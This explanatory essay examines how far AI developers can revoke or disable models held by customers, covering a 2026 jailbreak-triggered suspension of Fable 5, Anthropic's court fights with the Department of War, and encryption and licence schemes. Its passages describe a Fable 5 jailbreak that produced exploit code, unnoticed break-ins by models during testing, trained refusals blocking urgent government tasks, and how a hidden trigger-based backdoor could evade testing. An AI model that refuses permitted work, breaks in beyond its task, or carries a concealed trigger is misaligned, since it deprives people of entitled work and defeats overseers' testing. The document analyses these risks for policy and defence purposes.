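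This caution delays fixes. For a hosted model, the developer can find a fault in its logs, train a new classifier and switch it on for everyone. For an isolated copy, the customer may have to notice the fault first and tell the developer. Someone then has to bring the fix into the building, and the customer has to test and install it. The technique that worked on Fable 5 in June would have kept working against such a copy until the customer installed the fix.

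The danger during that time depends on who can reach the model. An isolated network has far fewer users than a public website, and they are easier to identify. But an insider could try one jailbreak after another without the developer noticing. Excessive caution also lasts longer. If training makes the model refuse legitimate medical or military questions, it will probably keep refusing some of them until a new version arrives.

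A developer can at least warn its customers. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to tell the appropriate US officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so the government can test them. This could help an agency that runs its own copy, if the warning reaches the people who manage it.

### The US government's order of June 12, 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide, three days after releasing them. Both share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

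Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's statement that day. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It cited national security but gave no details.

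Anthropic decided that it could comply with the directive only by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A typical account has an email address, a payment method and perhaps a rough location, none of which establishes citizenship. Many requests come from companies' software, with no identifiable person behind them. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because the directive also applied to foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

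The breadth of the order probably came from export law. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explains that US export rules can restrict a foreign national's access to controlled technology even inside the United States. Lawyers call such access a "deemed export". He had not seen the order but expected this to be its legal basis. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

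Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. In later tests, it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the code. The company argued that if such a finding justified withdrawing a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones, since no known safeguard resists every jailbreak. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

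The government still had reason to be cautious. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, and its safeguards kept those abilities from the general public. Officials who saw evidence of one way past the safeguards could reasonably want to know whether there were worse ones. It is less clear whether that justified an immediate order with no details, and Anthropic's tests suggest that this technique posed little extra danger.

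Access returned in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers who used Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there too.

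Fable 5 came back with the new classifier. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extremely strong. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and set up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, so it is unclear how far they were a government condition.

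The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The order to Anthropic worked so quickly because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled every running copy of Fable 5. If a hospital had held the model on its own isolated machines, Anthropic could not have switched that copy off, and the government would have had to deal with the hospital directly. The hospital might still have had a legal duty to keep foreign staff away from the model, but it knows who its staff are, so it could have kept the model running for its other staff.

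Hengesbaugh advised companies to plan for losing a model without warning and to consider spreading their work over several models. He noted that European commentators had responded to the order by calling for AI development closer to home. A delivered copy can also protect a customer against sudden loss of access, but the customer gives up the quick fixes that come with hosting.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

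A host can also cut off a single customer on its own initiative, as Microsoft did in September 2025. The previous month, The Guardian had reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for such surveillance, and the company opened a review.

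In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including information on the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore "ceased and disabled" particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

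Microsoft could stop the services because it hosted them, but it did not read the customer's files during the review because of its privacy commitments. It relied on its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. Microsoft learned that it might have a reason to stop the services from The Guardian, which Smith credited for its reporting and whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

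A host has to measure storage and computing to bill a customer, so its business records show roughly what the customer uses, even if it never reads the content. The seller of a model that runs on a customer's isolated machines may have no usage records, only the original invoice.

Unit 8200 had apparently moved its data by the time Microsoft acted. It took the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian's request for comment. Microsoft could end its own involvement, but a customer with its data and another supplier may be able to continue elsewhere.

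### When the customer does the cutting off

A government can also order its own agencies to stop using a model. After President Trump's February directive against Anthropic, the Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked access to Claude, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access a few days later. These details come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which later ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

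An agency can block a website or hosted service within hours, but the Department of War allowed 180 days to detach Claude from other software on its own systems.

The table compares a developer-hosted model, Claude Gov, and a model copy that a customer runs on its own isolated machines.

| | Hosted by the developer | Claude Gov | Customer's isolated machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | The developer, within its privacy terms | Not Anthropic | The customer and any outside operator |
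| Blocking a harmful request | The developer's classifiers and the model's training | The model's training only | The model's training, plus any classifier the customer runs |
| Finding patterns across customers | The developer, for the accounts whose logs it holds | Anthropic cannot include Claude Gov's users | The developer cannot include these users |
| Banning a user | The developer | The Department or its contractors | The customer |
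| Changing a classifier | The developer, sometimes within weeks | Anthropic needs the Department or its contractors to install it | The customer installs it |
| Installing a new model | The developer decides | Anthropic supplies it; cloud providers and the Department test it; the Department approves it | The customer decides, if it can get one |
| Keeping an old version | Until the developer retires it | Until the Department replaces or removes it | As long as the customer wants and its hardware lasts |
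| Live shut-off | The developer, at once | The Department or its contractors | The customer or its operator |
| Effect of a government order to the developer | Can end access the same day | Can stop new versions but not the running model | Can stop new versions but not the running model |

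## Can a developer shut down a model inside a classified network?

Anthropic had no way to shut down Claude once the model was running on the Department of War's classified systems. Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Department's memorandum on the company, warned in March 2026 that Anthropic might try to. By the summer, the government's lawyers were warning instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. Two federal courts then applied different statutes and reached opposite results on whether the Department could exclude the company.

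### Two forbidden uses

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and the Department of Defense has used Claude Gov since March 2025. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

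In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a further deployment on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. In emails to Michael, Amodei justified the bans largely by Claude's capabilities and limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought that it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended if it were used for surveillance, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI made possible.

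The Department's objection was about who makes operational decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael later cited a meeting on December 4, 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. The contract would have required that call, but Anthropic could not have stopped the model from answering if nobody made it. A commander could still reasonably object to having to call in the middle of an operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

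Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this wider ban.

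### The Department's claims in March

Michael's four-page memorandum of March 2 contains the Department's whole rationale. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the Department would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or back doors. A back door can be a hidden way into a system or a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular signal.

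Anthropic would need a connection to a running model to interfere with it, but would only need to act before delivery to hide a bias in the model. Michael did not distinguish between these two dangers or explain how Anthropic would do either. Lin found nothing in the administrative record, the file of documents behind an agency's decision, that described a technical means of interference "even at a high level".

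Most of the memorandum is about Anthropic's conduct. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on its restrictions, when it asked for what he called an approval role, and when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also cited an executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation.

The Department's own behaviour makes the fear of sabotage harder to believe. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new cybersecurity model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Lin asked why the government would seek such work from a suspected saboteur. The March email may have an explanation, since a customer can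 treat a supplier as a risk and still hope to settle with it. But a settlement over contract terms would not have stopped a supplier willing to secretly corrupt its own model.

### Ramasamy's sworn evidence

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, responded to the technical claims with a sworn declaration. He said that Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or a prime contractor, has no further part in running it, and has no back door or remote off switch.

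Ramasamy works for the company that stood to lose the business, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But the government was well placed to disprove his claim. Controlling a server remotely requires some route into it, such as an account, an open connection or a program that fetches instructions, and the people who run the Department's networks could look for one. The Department had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions", but it never told the court that it had found any.

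The government's lawyers did not rebut the declaration, and they relied on Ramasamy's description of the Department's testing to support one of their arguments. They complained that Anthropic should have sent his evidence to the Department instead of filing it in court, but the company had learned the reasons for its designation only after it sued. Lin treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. She used the declaration as technical background and said her reading of the statute would have been the same without it.

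Ramasamy's evidence rules out only Anthropic. The Department and the contractors running the machines could still have switched Claude off.

### From live interference to a corrupted version

When both sides asked Lin to decide the case without a trial, the government described the risk differently. It now warned that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" so that Claude reflected the company's "moral and policy judgments".

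Anthropic could sabotage a model during training without a connection to the classified network, and the Department would then install it. The altered behaviour could stay hidden until the model's input contained a certain date, place name or type of order. The model could then refuse to work or give subtly bad advice. An air gap would not keep the model out, because it would arrive through the approved route for new versions.

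A built-in trigger would still be a poor off switch, because Anthropic would have to choose it months ahead without knowing which operations the Department was planning. The company could not see whether the trigger had worked or cancel it. It would have more control over the timing if operators fed the model news articles or other outside text, because a phrase published there could act as a signal. No evidence in the California case suggested that Anthropic had built such a trigger.

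The new argument fits Hegseth's February order better than the old one did. He had ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services to the Department for up to six months. Anthropic told the appeals court that this contradicted the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Keeping Claude for six months would be reckless if Anthropic could disable it during a battle, but it makes more sense if the installed copy is stable and only a replacement might be corrupt.

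But the change also weakened the government's case. Its lawyers said the danger existed regardless of the Department's contractual rights, which would mean Anthropic could not have removed the danger by accepting "all lawful uses" on February 27. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left the Department's distrust of Anthropic as the only difference between it and other developers.

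The distrust had some basis. Any developer could in principle corrupt its model, so a customer has to judge which ones might want to. Anthropic had publicly objected to certain military uses, including lawful ones, which gives it a possible motive that a more compliant supplier lacks. Lin replied that the company had raised its objections openly, in negotiations that the record shows were respectful, and had offered to help the Department move to another supplier. That is hard to reconcile with a plan for covert sabotage, which would have had a better chance if the company had signed the contract and kept quiet.

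### Judge Lin's ruling under section 3252

The Department had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on March 9. The California case concerned the designation under section 3252 of title 10, a defence procurement law that lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and issued her final ruling on August 27.

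Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Lin read this as a law against covert acts. When Congress passed it, a Senate committee was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and in Lin's view a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

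The Department had also skipped steps the statute requires. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and tell congressional committees which ones he considered. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters without that explanation. The Department could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement, with Anthropic's help. The Department's lawyers replied that ordinary procurement would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. But Michael had not given that reason in his memorandum, and Lin pointed to existing rules on risky subcontractors.

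Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it notice and a chance to respond. On the Fifth Amendment claim, she reasoned that even if a future version of Claude might contain vulnerabilities, the Department decides when to deploy it, so no emergency excused acting without notice.

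Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. She ruled for the government on a few points, including Anthropic's claim that the President's order violated the separation of powers. Her ruling left the Department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling under section 4713

The second statute, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to its use go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

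At the hearing on May 19, two of the three judges seemed more worried about the nature of AI models than about remote access. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". On September 25, Rao and Katsas formed the majority that upheld the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

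Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contractual bans covered an overseas military operation had also left the Department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". The ruling concerned the "continued integration of Claude" into the Department's systems, and a customer that keeps taking new versions must keep trusting the company that trains them.

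Part of this argument holds without any suspicion of sabotage. Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a written set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Claude might apply those principles to a military request that nobody at Anthropic had considered. The company's values would then affect an operation inside a closed network that the company could not access.

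The wording of section 4713 also helped the government. Section 3252 covers only "an adversary", but section 4713 covers "any person", including anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
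| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Was there a covered risk? | No, because nothing suggested covert sabotage | Yes, with "ample support" |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes, promptly after the decision, with a chance to contest it |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

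Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) had urged a narrower reading, in which Congress meant section 4713 for "intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors". The company accepted that the Department may choose its contractors and argued that it should have used ordinary procurement powers to do so. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. (Anthropic's brief cites dictionaries too, for "malice", "manipulation" and "sabotage".)

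"Any person" plainly includes an American company, so the majority had good reason not to require a foreign enemy. Its reading of "manipulate" is more doubtful, because the word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. If openly training a model to refuse some requests counts as manipulation, the statute could cover every major developer, since they all do it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA was not a neutral observer, since it is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

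Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

The two rulings can stand together because they concern different statutes. Anthropic won the California case, but the exclusion under section 4713 still keeps Claude out of the Department's supply chain. On October 13 the company asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He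 based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive.

### Does control of the next version give control of this one?

The majority did not need to find that Anthropic controlled the copy of Claude already in use. Section 4713 is about risk, and a customer deciding whether to keep a supplier can reasonably consider what that supplier may deliver next year. But a customer's dependence on later versions is weaker evidence that the developer can revoke access than it may seem.

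It does not establish a way to shut off a model that is already running. If Anthropic learned from a news report that the Department was using Claude in an operation Anthropic objected to, it could immediately stop work on the next version, but the installed copy would keep answering prompts.

Withholding updates gives a developer real power, but it works slowly. The installed model falls out of date, and rival armed forces may get better ones. The harm to the customer depends on whether the model loses its value faster than the customer can replace it. If new versions came as quickly as Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5, a customer that received none would be about two versions behind after 180 days, the time the Department allowed itself to remove Claude. That might hardly matter for summarising documents, but it could matter a great deal for finding weaknesses in an enemy's software.

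Dependence on updates gives a developer influence that an armed force can't ignore. The developer could use it when negotiating the next contract, but not to stop an operation that had already begun. The customer also has influence because it can refuse to buy, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that the US government thought it could also force a developer to keep supplying.

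Excluding Anthropic still leaves the Department dependent on whichever closed developer it chooses, because that developer will train the new versions the Department needs. The Department could reduce this dependence by keeping two suppliers ready, or by using open-weight models that it can train itself.

Ending the licence would not stop the installed copy from running either. Anthropic could refuse to supply new versions until the Department stopped using the installed copy, but, as before, that pressure would work slowly.

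Claude's trained refusals, which the majority emphasised, do not fit any of the three meanings of revoking access. Anthropic sets them before delivery and cannot add to them in a deployed copy, and the Department can test for them before it relies on the model. Testers will not think of every situation, though. If Claude unexpectedly refuses an urgent task, the officer who needs the answer is no better off for that task than if someone had switched the model off.

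### How far testing can protect the Department

Lin gave considerable weight to the tests the cloud providers and the Department run before they accept a new version of Claude. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability if Anthropic introduced one.

Testing a new model before accepting it should work fairly well for catching refusals that Anthropic doesn't try to hide. Testers can ask the new model to assess a target, translate an intercepted message or plan a cyber operation, and compare its answers with the old model's. If the new model refuses too often, the Department can reject it and keep the old one.

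Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 100,000 prompts of a certain kind. If testers try *n* randomly chosen prompts of that kind, the chance that they see at least one dangerous answer is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

Testing with 10,000 prompts gives only about a 10% chance of seeing the bad answer. Raising that to 95% would take roughly 300,000 prompts, and the testers would also have to recognise the answer as bad. They could easily miss a subtle error in a long intelligence summary.

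A deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to find, because its designer can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to use. Testers can set the computer's clock forward in case the trigger is a date, but they cannot try every possible phrase, and adding more ordinary prompts would barely help. They can also examine the model's internal workings, but no known method can rule out every hidden behaviour in a large model. Developers can miss even behaviour that nobody tried to hide. Anthropic overlooked its models' break-ins for months, although they happened during its own tests and it had the full records.

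Lin's decision did not depend on perfect tests. She accepted that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update "without detection, if they wanted to", and saw this as a reason not to single out Anthropic. Any model that the Department did not train itself could have hidden behaviour, and excluding one developer reduces the risk only if that developer is more likely than its replacement to cause it. The evidence that Anthropic was more likely to do so was its public disagreement with the Department, while the evidence against was two years of work for national security agencies, an 18-month security vetting and consistent praise from government customers.

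The Department could also limit the damage from a hidden fault without excluding anyone. It could introduce a new version in a few offices first, have another company's model check important answers, or require a person to approve any action with serious consequences. Anthropic argued in its brief that the Secretary should have considered such "operational controls", and Lin found no sign that he had considered any alternative. The simplest precaution is to keep the previous version loaded, so that operators could go back to it if a new model stopped working during an operation, and Anthropic could not prevent them.

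## Can encryption and expiring licences give a developer an off switch?

Once installed, a copy of Claude can run without any further involvement from Anthropic. A developer can change this by encrypting the weights before delivery and keeping control of the key. If permission to use the key also expires, the developer can stop the customer from using the model by not renewing that permission. Companies already sell most of the parts for such a system, though mainly to stop people from copying the weights.

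### How an encrypted model starts on a customer's machine

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit. But to run a model, the computer has to decrypt the weights into memory, where an administrator could copy them. A secure enclave protects the weights at that stage too. On recent servers, the enclave is a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the computer that runs the model's software. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's operators never hold. Recent NVIDIA GPUs provide the same protection for the data they process.

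NVIDIA publishes a design, last updated in June 2026, for running a developer's secret model this way on a customer's servers. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the design, the developer keeps "exclusive control" of the weights, while the customer controls the prompts and replies, which the developer does not see. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence, which goes roughly like this:

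1. The developer encrypts the weights, and builds and signs the software that will run them. It places the decryption key on a key server, with rules about which machines may receive it.
2. The customer's staff install the encrypted files and start the confidential virtual machine.
3. A checking program, called a verifier, sends the machine a fresh random number.
4. The processor and the GPU answer with signed reports on their firmware, their settings and the software they have loaded. The reports include the random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. This exchange is remote attestation.
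5. The verifier compares the reports with a list of approved values. It rejects a machine with unexpected firmware, altered software or disabled security features.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends the key into the enclave over a secure channel. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting prompts.

In NVIDIA's design, the key server can be in the customer's own building. This may explain how a disconnected machine gets its model back after a power cut, a question that Cirrascale's chief executive left open about the sealed Gemini server. But it also weakens the developer's control, because to disable a key on a server inside a closed network, the developer needs either a connection to that server or an administrator there who will follow its instructions.

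Disabling the key may not take effect immediately either. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a model fails to decrypt "during boot or startup" if the developer has disabled its key. A running model already has its key, and a server can run for months without a restart.

To stop a running model, the developer has to add an expiring licence. The developer builds the software inside the enclave, so it can add a timer that shuts the model down and erases the key unless a new licence arrives. The customer can't simply delete the timer, because the altered software would fail attestation the next time it started. NVIDIA's published sequence has no expiry for the model's key, so the developer has to build one.

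The rest of the technology is already on sale. Fortanix's *Confidential AI for AI Model Owners* advertises a key-release service and quotes an engineer at the voice AI company ElevenLabs on using it to let governments, hospitals and banks run the company's models on their own servers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies that use its technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. Both are sellers' accounts of keeping models secret, and neither describes a developer cutting off a customer.

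### The cost in speed

The objection that enclaves make large models too slow has recently become weaker, though measurements on NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, vary considerably. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that the protection reduced output by 4–8%, and by less when the GPU handled more or longer requests at once.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger loss. Total output fell by about 15% for a model with 7 billion weights and about 17% for one with 30 billion. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. The larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, instead of about 40 without the protection. A hospital whose GPU is already close to its limit would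 therefore have to buy more hardware or accept slower replies.

Newer hardware loses less performance to confidential computing if engineers configure it well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared models running on the same machine with the protection on and off. Turning it on reduced output by about 1–3% on a well-configured system and by 30–40% with standard software.

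The researchers traced the difference to communication. The GPU calculates just as fast with the protection on, but each instruction from the processor has to cross an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test that imitated producing one token for each of several users, the processor sent about 181 instructions one at a time, and the step took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. When they bundled the instructions into a single package, it took 1.04 times as long.

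Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they did not measure how long attestation and start-up take. Even so, speed no longer seems a good reason to reject an enclave on the newest GPUs, at least for customers whose engineers can configure it.

### How long a model runs after renewal stops

Suppose each licence lasts *L* days and the developer renews it every *R* days, where *R* is less than *L*. If the developer decides to stop *d* days after the latest renewal, the current licence has *L* − *d* days left. Since *d* is somewhere between 0 and *R*,

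L − R ≤ days of continued use ≤ L

| Licence length (L) | Renewed every (R) | Use continues after renewal stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 day | 1 to 2 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 29 to 30 days |
| 45 days | 30 days | 15 to 45 days |

Renewing a long licence more often hardly speeds up revocation. If each licence lasts 30 days, a developer that renews it every hour would still have to wait about a month for access to end.

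The US government's order of June 12, 2026, which took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, shows how much licence length matters. If a hospital had held a copy in an enclave and Anthropic had stopped renewing its licence on the day of the order, the hospital could have used the model throughout the suspension with a 30-day licence renewed daily, but would have lost it by June 14 with a 2-day licence.

A short licence makes accidents more dangerous, though. The enclave cannot distinguish a developer's refusal to renew from a broken cable or a crashed licence server, so a site that loses contact by accident keeps its model only as long as one that the developer has cut off. With a 2-day licence, a fault on Friday evening would stop the model before Monday morning, whereas a 30-day licence renewed daily would give the hospital's staff at least 29 days to repair the connection.

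No choice of *L* and *R* avoids this. Each extra day that a customer can work without contact adds a day to the developer's wait for revocation to take effect. A warship that spends three months at sea without a connection needs a licence of more than 90 days. A developer that objects to something the ship does in its first week can't stop the model until around the end of the voyage.

The developer could give the customer more warning by announcing in advance that it will not renew. But even a 30-day licence gives the customer much less time to replace the model than the 180 days the Department of War gave itself to remove Claude. An agency that depends on the model might insist on a licence at least as long as it needs to switch suppliers, and the developer's off switch would then take about six months to work.

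### Renewal by hand on an isolated network

On an air-gapped network, someone has to carry licence renewals in. A technician could copy a signed licence file to a portable drive, take it through the site's security checks and load it on the server. The software in the enclave would then check the developer's signature and extend the expiry date.

The timing is calculated the same way, except that *R* is now the time between courier visits. If a courier comes every 30 days and the licence lasts 45, the site can keep using the model for 15 to 45 days after the developer stops issuing licences. The model also keeps running if the courier is up to 15 days late. A site that wants to allow for longer delays needs a longer licence, which makes revocation slower.

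Getting data out of a classified network is harder than getting it in. If the developer wants a fresh attestation report before each renewal, officials first have to confirm that the file contains no secrets, and someone then has to carry it off the network. The site could instead run the check itself. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for this, Trust Outpost, which keeps the necessary reference data on site and suits air-gapped systems. But the developer then has to trust a checking system that its customer operates. The site also has a second set of files to keep current, because NVIDIA's tests require attestation to fail if the reference data has expired.

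The owner of an isolated server normally sets its clock and could keep a licence from expiring by repeatedly turning the clock back. A trusted clock prevents this, because the enclave can read it but the owner can't adjust it. The developer could also use signed time messages from an outside clock, but an isolated site would have to import those by hand as well. To stop the customer from reusing an old licence, the hardware can keep a counter that only goes up and accept each licence number once.

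A usage counter avoids the need for a clock. The licence would permit a certain number of tokens, after which the model stops:

days of continued use = tokens left ÷ tokens used per day

On the 16-GPU system that Pan and colleagues studied, a licence for 500 million tokens would last about a month if the machines ran eight hours a day, or ten days if they ran day and night. A fixed token allowance suits a hospital with steady demand but works badly for an armed force, which would use up its tokens fastest in a crisis. It also makes revocation less predictable, because a customer that expects a dispute could save its tokens and use them later.

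### Locking some of a model's abilities

*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes encrypting a model's abilities separately, so that a hospital could receive the key for medical questions but not the key for writing computer code.

They begin by running sample texts for each task and measuring how active each of the model's neurons is. (A neuron is a small unit of the network with its own weights.) They then score every neuron for every task:

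score = average activity on this task − λ × highest average activity on any other task

The number λ sets how much a neuron's score drops for being useful for other tasks. The highest-scoring neurons for a task form its group, and the developer encrypts each group with its own key. If two tasks need the same neuron, the key for either task unlocks it. The customer's software removes any neurons it can't decrypt and runs the model with the rest.

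Every customer downloads the same encrypted file, so the developer can change a customer's permissions by sending only a new key. In a test with a 6.7-billion-weight model, the key update was 694 bytes, while resending the model would have taken 6.4 gigabytes. The customer's machine then needed between 45 seconds and about three minutes to decrypt the weights.

The tests measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly. Without any keys, it scored zero. According to the paper's summary, accuracy fell below 25% on locked tasks and by less than 2% on permitted ones. The detailed results are more mixed. With Gemma-2-27b, an open-weight model from Google, locking the coding and health tasks together only reduced accuracy on code from 82% to 51%. With a different combination of locks, accuracy on a permitted story-writing task fell from 60% to 56%.

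It is hard to tell from these scores how useful a model is. In one example, the model could no longer write meaningful code although its accuracy on code was still above 35%. Its accuracy on a set of malicious programs fell from 59% to 15%. It is less clear what a model at 51% could still do.

SecNeuron is better at withholding an ability from the start than at revoking it later. A customer that has decrypted the neurons for a task can save a readable copy and ignore later changes to its permissions. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the keys and decrypted weights in a secure enclave, but the developer would then depend on attestation and licence renewal again.

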